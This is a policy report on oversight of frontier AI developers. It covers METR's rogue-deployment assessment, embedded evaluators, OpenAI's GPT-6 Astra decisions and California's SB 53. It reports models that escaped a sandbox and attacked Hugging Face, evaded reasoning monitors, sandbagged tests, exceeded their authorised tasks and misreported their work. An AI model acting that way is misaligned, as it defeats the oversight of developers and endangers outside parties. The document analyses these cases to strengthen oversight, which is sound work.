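All three levels concern what a model can do and show little about how a company uses and supervises its models internally. METR studied this internal use and supervision in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot covered 16 February to 16 March, and METR published the results in its Frontier Risk Report on 19 May 2026.

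Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their unedited written reasoning. The companies also answered a detailed questionnaire about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was going. METR combined this with its own tests and public evidence. It then wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the companies on which non-public facts it could disclose, and wrote the public report.

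METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence under means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would let them succeed). It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to create one that could withstand serious efforts to stop it. It expected such deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026.

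METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development to date. METR is not a neutral judge of that, but the process improved on earlier ones in important ways. It covered whole companies and was not tied to a new model's release, so it could include models that the public might never see. The companies also had no right to approve the final report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made small corrections and additions in response.

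The companies kept considerable power over the evidence, however. Each could redact non-public information about itself, and METR noted a redaction explicitly only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that this was a subjective judgement and that some interesting supporting details were redacted without a specific note. Until a company approved the release of its information, it could also leave the pilot for any reason without METR disclosing that it had left. If companies with worse practices are more likely to leave, those that remain will make the industry look safer than it is.

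METR says its need for good working relationships with the companies influenced both the silent exit and its reluctance to contest redactions. A reader commenting on METR's summary concluded that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That seems right for a voluntary process, because a company can release a model without METR, but METR can't do this work without access.

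The pressure is mostly to understate the risk, so it gives little reason to doubt METR's finding that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment. The reassuring finding, that agents could not make such a deployment robust, is more open to doubt because it depends partly on how fully the companies described their own monitoring. METR also chose not to invite comparisons between companies, so customers and regulators can't easily tell from the report whose safeguards are weakest.

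### Putting evaluators inside the company

In an embedded assessment, evaluators get the kind of access an employee has to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, GovAI, 21 September 2026) proposes such assessments and describes two early trials.

In the first trial, at Anthropic in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents. The evaluator found several previously unknown weaknesses. In one, changing a single setting caused the system to misclassify an agent's activity, which made monitoring much less likely. METR considered this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The evaluator also found a bug that left some agents' activity unmonitored, and Anthropic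 fixed it within a day.

The second trial followed an accident in July, when OpenAI models escaped from a sealed environment during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the models' behaviour. They spent six days there instead of the planned two, because OpenAI agreed to further visits to fill gaps in the evidence. Even so, they couldn't question the model involved or examine the relevant infrastructure data directly. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

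These trials are encouraging evidence that embedded work can find things that remote testing would probably miss. They don't show how often, because both were small and nobody assessed the same systems remotely for comparison.

Charnock and colleagues want developers to begin embedded assessments now, covering at least three areas:

- **Monitoring of internal agents.** Evaluators would check whether monitors cover the activity that matters, whether they catch harmful behaviour, and whether staff respond to alerts.
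- **Security controls and permissions.** They would examine what agents may reach and try to find ways around the limits.
- **Alignment.** They would study whether models develop unwanted aims during training, and whether the methods that prevent this will still work on more capable models.

Alignment is the hardest to assess and perhaps the one where access matters most. While OpenAI was training its o3 model to be more capable, the share of cases in which it mentioned being tested rose from 2% to over 20%. Other warning signs may appear during training and then become hidden, for instance if the model learns to describe its plans innocently. An assessor who sees only the finished model would miss them. Developers' own checks can also fail. Anthropic's automated tests found no severe misalignment in a reward-seeking model called Hacker-Opus, although it was strongly inclined to join a simulated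 version of the Hugging Face attack.

Evaluators would have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. A developer could refuse a further request only if it gave them a specific reason. The evaluators would test systems, interview staff and read internal records, then compare the findings. For example, if a policy says that someone reviews every alert but the engineers describe a backlog, the evaluators would know to investigate that difference.

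The assessments would be continuous, because a company can change its models, tools and monitoring between visits. The American nuclear regulator already keeps at least two resident inspectors at every power plant, and the banking regulator has a permanent presence at the largest banks. Serious incidents or major changes at an AI company would prompt additional investigations. Where continuous work isn't yet possible, Charnock and colleagues would accept, only temporarily, regular reviews that last as long as the evidence requires.

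Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter, with their findings, evidence, doubts and any recommendations the developer hadn't yet addressed. The developer could redact sensitive information but not a finding that merely made it look bad, and the evaluators would say whether any redaction affected their conclusions. The developer would then publish a response, including a timetable and its reasons for rejecting any recommendation.

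The evaluators would also report to a senior employee responsible for safety, who would have to oversee the company's response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body. Charnock and colleagues eventually want evaluators to take the gravest concerns to a government body if the company fails to act. They acknowledge that developers may resist this while participation is voluntary, and they don't specify which findings should trigger escalation at any stage. This gap matters because evaluators and executives are most likely to disagree about what counts as serious when a fix would be expensive.

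### What could go wrong with embedded work

Employees may tell visiting evaluators things they would not put in writing, and evaluators may overhear plans unrelated to safety. Developers could limit the risk to their trade secrets by supplying the evaluators' laptops, logging what they open, and temporarily barring them from joining a competitor. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators under such restrictions may pose less risk in some respects than employees, who may be able to move straight to a rival.

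Legal exposure is harder to remove. An American court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a security breach, and a court could also order the disclosure of an evaluator's notes. A company that invites scrutiny could therefore create evidence against itself, a risk it could avoid by refusing. Charnock and colleagues mostly accept this as a drawback of credible assessment. They also discuss exit clauses that would let a developer block publication of the findings, which might encourage hesitant companies to take part. But such a clause would bring back much of the weakness of METR's silent exit, even if the evaluators could still disclose that the review had taken place. The paper's final recommendations are stronger and leave editorial control with the evaluators.

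Evaluators who spend months in a developer's office may also come to see problems as its staff do. Their organisations could rotate them or have colleagues outside the company review the findings. Rotation means losing knowledge, though, because each newcomer has to learn the developer's systems. Qualified evaluators are also scarce, and placing them permanently at several companies could leave fewer to test models before release.

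In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He promised an outside team ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then committed to giving independent evaluators access like an employee's. xAI's Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella expressed general support. These were the companies' positions as of 21 September. Charnock and colleagues describe only Anthropic's arrangement as explicitly ongoing.

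Amodei's proposed limits on redaction are close to GovAI's. Anthropic could remove material that is sensitive for security or commercial reasons, legally privileged, or confidential to someone else, but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. The commercial exception could become very broad, because almost everything an evaluator sees inside an AI company has some commercial value. How well these limits worked would therefore depend largely on whether evaluators could tell the public when a redaction had weakened their report.

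### Whether companies act on what outsiders find

An assessment reduces risk only if someone responds to it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a study by Stephen Casper and three co-authors dated 18 November 2026, looked for public evidence that companies respond to assessments. The researchers collected 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models from 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

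Most findings didn't call for a response, so the researchers first selected 211 unfavourable findings about a named model or developer that could be a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. The researchers then looked for a specific and proportionate response to each, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company documented it publicly and explicitly connected it with the finding.

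The researchers found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. Governments did little more, with some documented effect on policy for 40 of the 211 findings and binding action in only one case.

Companies may have acted on some of the 154 warnings behind the 86% figure. A company may fix a weakness quietly to avoid helping attackers, or include the fix in a general update without crediting anyone. If Anthropic had repaired the bug in its monitoring but left METR to announce the repair, the case would not have met the study's definition. The result also depends on the researchers' judgement of which findings were significant and which responses were proportionate. Casper co-wrote both the paper on access levels and the proposal for embedded assessments, so the three works aren't independent support for stronger oversight.

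Still, the result would be reassuring only if quiet fixes were very common. Even if companies had quietly and adequately dealt with half of the 154 findings, the other 77, or 43% of the 179, would still have had no proportionate response. Outsiders also can't tell which findings were quietly fixed, so they can't check whether the fixes worked or give companies credit for them.

Casper and his co-authors compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that formal procedures for responding to findings, verifying fixes and following up could make companies' responses more consistent. GovAI's proposed response reports would provide part of such a procedure, even while assessments remain voluntary, because developers would have to list both the recommendations they adopted and those they rejected. Embedded evaluators could then test the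 fixes, and the public could learn whether a company had acted while the technical details stayed private.

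## How findings decide training, internal use and release

An outside evaluator can find a serious flaw but have no power to delay a release. Developers keep that power, so the effect of a finding depends on who inside the company receives it and what they have promised to do about it.

### Who decides

Most developers keep the team that tests a model separate from the team that builds it, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Some also have reviewers who check the testers' methods and ask whether a different approach would have changed the conclusion. Developers may also separate the testers from whoever makes the final decision, so that technical staff can report a bad result without being held responsible for the delay it causes.

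The Forum says the final decision typically belongs to designated people who can stop a release or a training run and are formally responsible for accepting the residual risk. If nobody has that responsibility, each team can assume that another has approved the risk. The designated people also have to balance safety against the company's other priorities, so the person who accepts the risk may also be under pressure to meet a launch date.

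Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. Executives can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The advisers can't stop a release themselves, but if executives reject a recommendation, the board can ask about that specific decision. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that its judgements about whether a model's protections are sufficient "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, which leaves it unclear how many of these judgements the group sees.

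Some developers also fix a test's research questions, scoring criteria and planned analysis in writing before running it. The Forum warns that testers often discover flaws in a test only while running it, so a fixed plan can sometimes do harm. A developer could allow changes to the plan and record the reason for each.

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents, and asked them to record in writing their decisions about whether to proceed. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies want a structured risk assessment before a training run, evaluation or deployment starts, although one assessment can cover several runs. Work should begin only once the organisation's leaders are satisfied with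 the level of risk. After an incident, the organisation should document its decision to restart and the residual risk it accepted. If something later goes wrong, investigators can use these records to see whether the leaders knew about the danger and accepted it.

### Five possible decisions

The people in charge have more choices than release or no release.

| Decision | When it makes sense | Example from 2026 |
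|---|---|---|
| Proceed | The model adds little to one already judged acceptable | Claude Opus 5 |
| Add safeguards | The model has or may have a dangerous ability, and safeguards can keep attackers from using it | Claude Mythos 5 |
| Limit access | Some trusted users need an ability that would be dangerous in general use | The advanced cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra |
| Delay | The developer needs more evidence, better safeguards or more training | GPT-6.1 Astra |
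| Stop | The developer no longer trusts its safeguards to contain the model | An unreleased OpenAI model involved in the attack on Hugging Face |

Anthropic justified releasing Opus 5 in July partly by comparing it with Claude Fable 5, which the company had assessed as posing very low alignment risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new worrying tendencies. Three weeks later, Anthropic's August Risk Report raised the company's estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Opus 5 hadn't caused the change, but the argument for releasing it had relied on the earlier "very low" rating, which Anthropic had become less sure of.

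Anthropic went ahead with its next release despite the higher rating. In its September model report for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, it attributed its changed judgement to "increased uncertainty" after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. It also described the two models as having the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any it had released. Continuing may have been the right decision, since the rating was still "low". But such a scale doesn't show readers which rating would have led Anthropic to decide differently.

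### How OpenAI decided on GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra is the best-documented case because OpenAI announced its doubts before it had finished testing. On 7 August, OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for cyber abilities, paused its less secure work on the model, and promised more tests and slower development, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model at the High level. At Critical, the next level up, OpenAI also needs them during development, even if it never plans a release.

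Further tests confirmed the suspicion. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new set from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws in the process. In separate expert-led tests, it found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and built working attacks from them.

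The Critical threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, but these examples cover only a few, so OpenAI had to generalise from them. It took the more cautious view and assigned the level on 1 September.

Two days later OpenAI released the model. To justify the release, it had to show that its safeguards covered both misuse by people and harm that Astra might cause on its own initiative.

For misuse, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but 8.5% still got through. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Refusals alone therefore couldn't justify the release, so OpenAI added filters, stricter treatment of accounts it considers risky, and a search for abuse across conversations.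 It also limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

To assess whether models might cause harm on their own initiative, OpenAI designed a test based on the Hugging Face incident. It gave models extremely hard or impossible security tasks and watched whether they tried to break into the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra's result is more reassuring if OpenAI ran many tests. After 50 tests without an attempt, for example, the true rate could still be almost 6%.

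The most worrying evidence appears in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of Astra's release. OpenAI partly relies on monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Astra has more control over that reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When OpenAI told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught, and it sometimes got past the internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI points out that it had told the model to hide in most of these tests, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor overall. Still, OpenAI released a more capable model even though monitoring, its second line of defence against misaligned actions, had become less reliable.

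Later outside tests also made Astra look less well-behaved than OpenAI's own tests had. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on simulated software suppliers. The Next Web gave the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for Sol, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. AISI and OpenAI tested different situations, and a more capable model may finish attacks that a weaker one would fail to complete. But AISI's results are still a good reason not to assume that a model with a perfect score on one test of restraint will show the same restraint elsewhere.

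The release came less than four weeks after OpenAI's first warning. Charnock and colleagues want about that long, 20 business days, for even the most limited outside assessment.

OpenAI warned that its safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) explained that users of ChatGPT or the programming tool Codex may have to review an action before the model continues, while a task running through the programming interface stops. Some of the people slowed down are defenders looking for flaws before attackers find them, so restricting cyber functions can reduce safety as well as increase it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that safety monitoring would also raise the computing OpenAI needs during development by 20%.

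After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also paused certain frontier training runs for two weeks, including some for Astra, and held back larger runs for future versions until it had set stricter requirements. It restarted the largest run on 28 August and kept some smaller experiments on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had added monitoring because it learned of the attack only a week after it happened, and that after the attack it had deactivated another unreleased model that played a key role.

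### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but shelved the release at the end of September because the model had done badly in alignment tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that in some tests the model didn't accurately disclose what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on how it described its work to users.

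Jain described a trade-off behind the result. OpenAI had wanted to reduce "laziness", a model's tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. The new version gave up less often, but a model that persists through obstacles may also persist when it should stop and ask permission. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reported that OpenAI would keep the underlying model and train it further.

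This decision came at a bad time for OpenAI, just before its developer conference and on the day Anthropic released a competing model, so it is real evidence that safety staff can affect a launch. It is weaker evidence about what OpenAI would do with a model that customers badly wanted, because a model that misreports its own work is also a poor product. The decision didn't depend on any of the capability thresholds that take up most of OpenAI's framework. Jain described the alignment standard in words, and outsiders have no figure they can use to check whether the next model meets it.

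On 18 November, OpenAI still cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. It has since tested a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

In a separate incident on 20 September, an OpenAI model in training that was supposed to have no internet access reached a public chatbot. Mint reported that the monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes but that the run stopped only about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had added further precautions. In their practices from the following month, the American agencies recommend shutting down affected agents automatically, which would remove most of such a delay. They also recommend replaying the incident before restarting, to confirm that the new controls would have caught it.

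### What "cannot rule out" does to the burden of proof

Some rules require a developer to restrict a model once tests show that it is dangerous. A "cannot rule out" rule requires the developer to restrict the model unless tests show that it isn't dangerous. This second kind of rule is much better when tests are unreliable, because a developer that tests badly will find little evidence of danger, and under the first kind it could release its model for that reason.

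Taken literally, though, the second rule would restrict every model forever, because no evaluation can prove that a model lacks an ability. A developer has to decide how much doubt it will tolerate, and that should depend on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose extra safeguards would cost a company $20 million in delays and lost sales, but would prevent an expected $1 billion of harm if the model had the dangerous ability. The safeguards would be worth their cost whenever the chance that the model has the ability exceeds 20 ÷ 1,000, or 2%. A company that added them only when the ability was more likely than not would go without worthwhile safeguards whenever the chance was between 2% and 50%.

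No developer in these cases published such a figure. The consequences showed in early 2026, when Anthropic had to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached a higher threshold for autonomous abilities. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critical forum post, notes that with one experimental set-up the model made a program run 427 times faster, above the task's threshold of 100 times. Anthropic acknowledged being in a "gray zone" where its tests no longer gave a clear answer. It then ruled out the higher threshold based mainly on the staff survey that METR later criticised.

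So the burden of proof weakened just as the tests became less reassuring. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the release but thought that Anthropic's process was breaking down and wasn't on track to reliably get the right answer on Opus 5. It is fair to judge the decision and the process separately, because a company can make the right decision about one model using a method that would fail on a more dangerous one.

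Developers seem to accept the burden of proof more easily when the next step is manageable. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stricter safeguards in 2025 because it couldn't rule out a dangerous ability, and it had those safeguards ready. OpenAI could slow down work on Astra for a few weeks. If the required response were to stop development for a year, accepting the same burden would be much harder, and a company would have a strong reason to find that it could rule the ability out.

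### When the next threshold is always further away

Anthropic's September 2026 model report for Claude Opus 5.5 found that the model had reached the company's first threshold for chemical and biological weapons (CB-1), which concerns help with known weapons, but not the second (CB-2), which concerns new ones. Anthropic had come to the same conclusions about Claude Mythos 5 in June.

The second conclusion depends heavily on how Anthropic words the threshold. Version 3.3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy rewrote CB-2, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The older description focused on assistance to moderately resourced teams with expert support, while the new one requires that a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the two descriptions can lead to different verdicts.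 In its June report, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", yet judged CB-2 not crossed. A model that significantly helps a capable team could plausibly meet the older threshold while falling far short of the new one.

Anthropic may have had good reasons for the new wording, since the old wording was vague about how much assistance counts. But a company that makes a threshold harder to meet as its models approach it should also report whether those models meet the old threshold, at least for the first few models after the change, so that readers can see whether the new wording affected the decision.

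gentic.news, a small AI news site, makes a related argument about thresholds for extreme abilities. Nobody can test directly whether a model could replace the leading experts in weapons development, so the available evidence will nearly always fall short, and "not crossed" becomes the likely verdict whatever the truth. The site suggests intermediate warning levels, much like the buffer thresholds in the UK government's 2023 guide. A developer can test for those, and reaching one would mean that it has to justify continuing.

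Anthropic sensibly applied its CB-2 protections to Mythos 5 even though its formal verdict did not require them, so the verdict made less difference to attackers. The verdict still matters because Anthropic can later withdraw a voluntary protection more easily than one its policy requires.

### Anthropic's changed commitment to pause

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards for a model's abilities. Version 3.0 of its policy, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

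The argument for the change is that if a careful company stops while its rivals continue, customers and researchers may move to the rivals, and the most capable models will then come from companies with weaker safeguards. A pause would then harm Anthropic greatly while doing very little to reduce the world's risk. The argument is strongest when the pause is long and several rivals have models about as capable as the company's own.

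"The end of voluntary pauses", an article in Transformer, raises a serious worry. When the race is closest, a company is least likely to have a significant lead and is under the most pressure to cut corners, so the promise is weakest in the situation it was written for. Anthropic also judges the size of its own lead, and every competitor could give the same reason for continuing. If all of them did, none would pause, even if each would prefer that they all pause.

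Version 3.0 drops the fixed rule and relies more on published plans for safety work and on the Risk Reports. Readers can now examine Anthropic's reasoning in more detail, as METR did, but they no longer have a fixed rule to check the company's conduct against. METR's December 2025 survey used the older version, so it credited Anthropic with conditions for halting development.

OpenAI's pauses later in the year are evidence against the most pessimistic version of the competition argument. The company stopped some of its most important training for two weeks without any agreement from its rivals, and still released its flagship model in early September. But the pause was short and followed an embarrassing accident. There is no comparable evidence on whether a company would stop for six months because its safeguards weren't ready.

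### Why assessment has to begin before release

An amateur who wants to misuse a model usually can't do so until the developer releases it widely. The Frontier Model Forum therefore considers it reasonable to assess that kind of risk close to the release date. An assessment at that point is too late for dangers that start earlier. A model might act on its own inside the company or deceive the people testing it, and a sophisticated attacker might steal the weights during training.

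The Forum suggests that developers prepare before training a model that may go well beyond existing ones. They can work out new threat models, change the training data or plan closer monitoring. If early tests show a jump in risky abilities, they can limit the model to essential teams until safeguards are in place. Small, planned increases in ability need fewer precautions because they are less likely to bring surprises.

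According to IAPS, developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible public release, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. During that time, staff may give a model access to code, computing power and other systems that no customer would give it. The attack on Hugging Face happened during OpenAI's internal testing before release.

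IAPS's guide to reporting on internal use asks developers to:

- write a new risk report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally
- describe their safeguards and the residual risk, and argue why the model is safe to use
- report indicators for each combination of threat and risk factor, concentrating on the most capable or riskiest internal model
- send the indicators about insider threats to regulators in confidence, rather than putting them in a public summary.

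In IAPS's scheme, harm requires three risk factors together with at least one of two threats, much as METR looked for means, motive and opportunity. A developer could argue that a model is safe by giving convincing evidence that one factor is missing. This makes the report easier to write, but the argument depends entirely on that factor staying absent as the model gains new tools and permissions. A large change in what the same model is allowed to access is therefore reason for a new report too.

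OpenAI's policy on when to assess risk became firmer during 2026. Its May *Frontier Governance Framework* says only that risk assessment "may take place" throughout a model's lifecycle, including during development. By September, Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before employees could use it. In November, OpenAI described a required safety review between research, internal use and release.

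OpenAI also relies on different protections at each stage. During training, when it knows least about a model's behaviour, it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring. It now thinks frontier models should be trained without live internet access, and it has its strongest models repeatedly try to escape the isolated environment. Once employees or customers use a model for practical work, the model needs some access and cannot be fully isolated, so the developer has to trust its alignment more. The review before internal use is at least as important as the one before release, because internal use is when a model first gets access to the company's real work.

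In October, AISI made a similar point about timing in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). It says rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, especially because risks now emerge during development itself. AISI supports the British government's aim that the most capable systems be developed securely and with appropriate transparency. It wants developers to work with it on new technical practices and controls, which could later inform formal standards, but it isn't trying to make any of them compulsory.

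The institute had recently needed to apply such controls to its own evaluations. In August it reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their task. The institute had given the agents internet access to imitate a real attacker's tools. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and set three conditions for resuming them: tighter control of internet access, real-time monitoring, and a review of how it designs its tests and their environments. By 1 October it had made these changes and could resume most of its work.

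AISI named its conditions for resuming testing in advance and then published what it had done about each. Few developers have done this for their own pauses. Pausing was also easier for AISI, because a government institute that stops testing loses some research time, while a company that stops training may lose its place in the market.

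## What laws and governments ask developers to show

Until recently, a developer that broke its own safety framework risked little more than bad publicity. Laws in California and the European Union (EU) now penalize developers for breaking some of the commitments in these frameworks. The laws specify in detail what developers must write down and who must receive it, but they let developers decide how much risk is acceptable.

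### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. The Act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later rounds of training count towards the total, so a hypothetical company that used 8 × 10²⁵ operations for the original training and 3 × 10²⁵ for later reinforcement learning would exceed the threshold, with 1.1 × 10²⁶. Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

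A large developer has to publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, secures its weights and handles the risks of internal use. But the Act doesn't set thresholds or specify which safeguards are sufficient, so a company that acts only on extremely dangerous capabilities can comply as fully as a more cautious competitor.

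Companies can still change their frameworks, but if a change is material, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A change like Anthropic's rewording of its threshold for novel weapons would need a published justification if it counts as material, but no one outside the company has to accept the justification.

Under the Act, a large developer releasing a new frontier model must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can include these in a system card but must publish them by the time of release, so a delay of several weeks, like the one with Gemini 2.5 Pro, would break the law for any model the Act covers. The Act sets no minimum level of detail and only encourages companies to match industry best practice, so the poor entry for the invented Heron 3, which gave a score without any comparison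 with experts, might well be enough.

For a model that only its employees use, a company sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The company doesn't have to publish a report, and the public can't request the summaries. Late changes to the bill removed internal-use assessments from the public disclosure rules, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. There is a good case for keeping the summaries confidential, because they may describe weaknesses that the company hasn't fixed. The schedule is harder to defend, because employees could use a dangerous new model for many weeks before the state learned about it.

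### Which harms and incidents count

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

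The Act's definition covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without human oversight, so it seems to exclude an attack on a power grid in which a criminal closely directs the model. Yet help for human attackers is central to most companies' cyber thresholds. A developer that assessed only what the Act defines could skip much of its usual cyber testing.

The Act is stricter about baselines. It excludes risks from information only if people can already find that information in a similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer on the grounds that a competitor's chatbot gives the same one. This should limit the risk creep that worries the Frontier Model Forum.

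Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or injury. The only kind of incident that requires no actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

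OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July but apparently injured nobody, so OpenAI probably had no duty to report the incident under SB 53 unless the models' behaviour met the definition of deception. *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reported that Governor Gavin Newsom asked experts in September to consider adding loss-of-control incidents like this one to the definition of a reportable incident.

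The penalties are small. The maximum is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million before the late changes, and only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. That maximum is 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year and 0.002% for one that earns $50 billion. A company that neglected several duties could owe more, but the fines might still cost it less than delaying a product.

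### How California would check companies' claims

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the Act provides no systematic way to verify compliance. The group, which campaigns for stricter rules, expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The text of the Act supports this criticism, because the Office of Emergency Services receives summaries and reviews incident reports, but the Act does not require it to test models or inspect companies.

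Whistleblowers are therefore important. The Act protects employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns. Legislators removed contractors from this protection, so an outside evaluator working in a company's office probably isn't covered.

Companies also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. A company that wrongly said its biological filters were on for everyone wouldn't have broken this rule if it reasonably believed they were. That is fair to companies, but the threat of a fine won't reveal honest mistakes, so someone has to look for them.

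The principle behind SB 53 is "trust but verify", which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) set out before the legislature passed the Act. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the Act into practice, presents the principle as an answer to a dilemma. Legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Under SB 53, legislators trust companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence for them, and the Act is meant to let government bodies verify what the companies claim. Legislators can then use the evidence to write better laws.

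So far the Act relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying their claims. Singer and colleagues accept that it is only a first step and set three broad priorities for California: strengthening the organisations that evaluate AI, making sure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and preparing for AI systems that fully automate AI research.

They also want California to decide early how detailed companies' frameworks should be, because they expect the first decisions to shape practice for years. The Act penalises a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, which gives companies a reason to make vague promises. It is easier to show that a company skipped a laboratory trial it had promised to run every six months than to show that it failed to "assess risks appropriately".

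Laws that prescribe too much detail would also cause problems. If a state had required particular biology benchmarks in 2024, companies might now have to run tests that no longer distinguish between good models. It would be better to require developers to specify precisely what their thresholds are, who decides, and what happens when a model crosses a threshold, while leaving them free to improve their tests.

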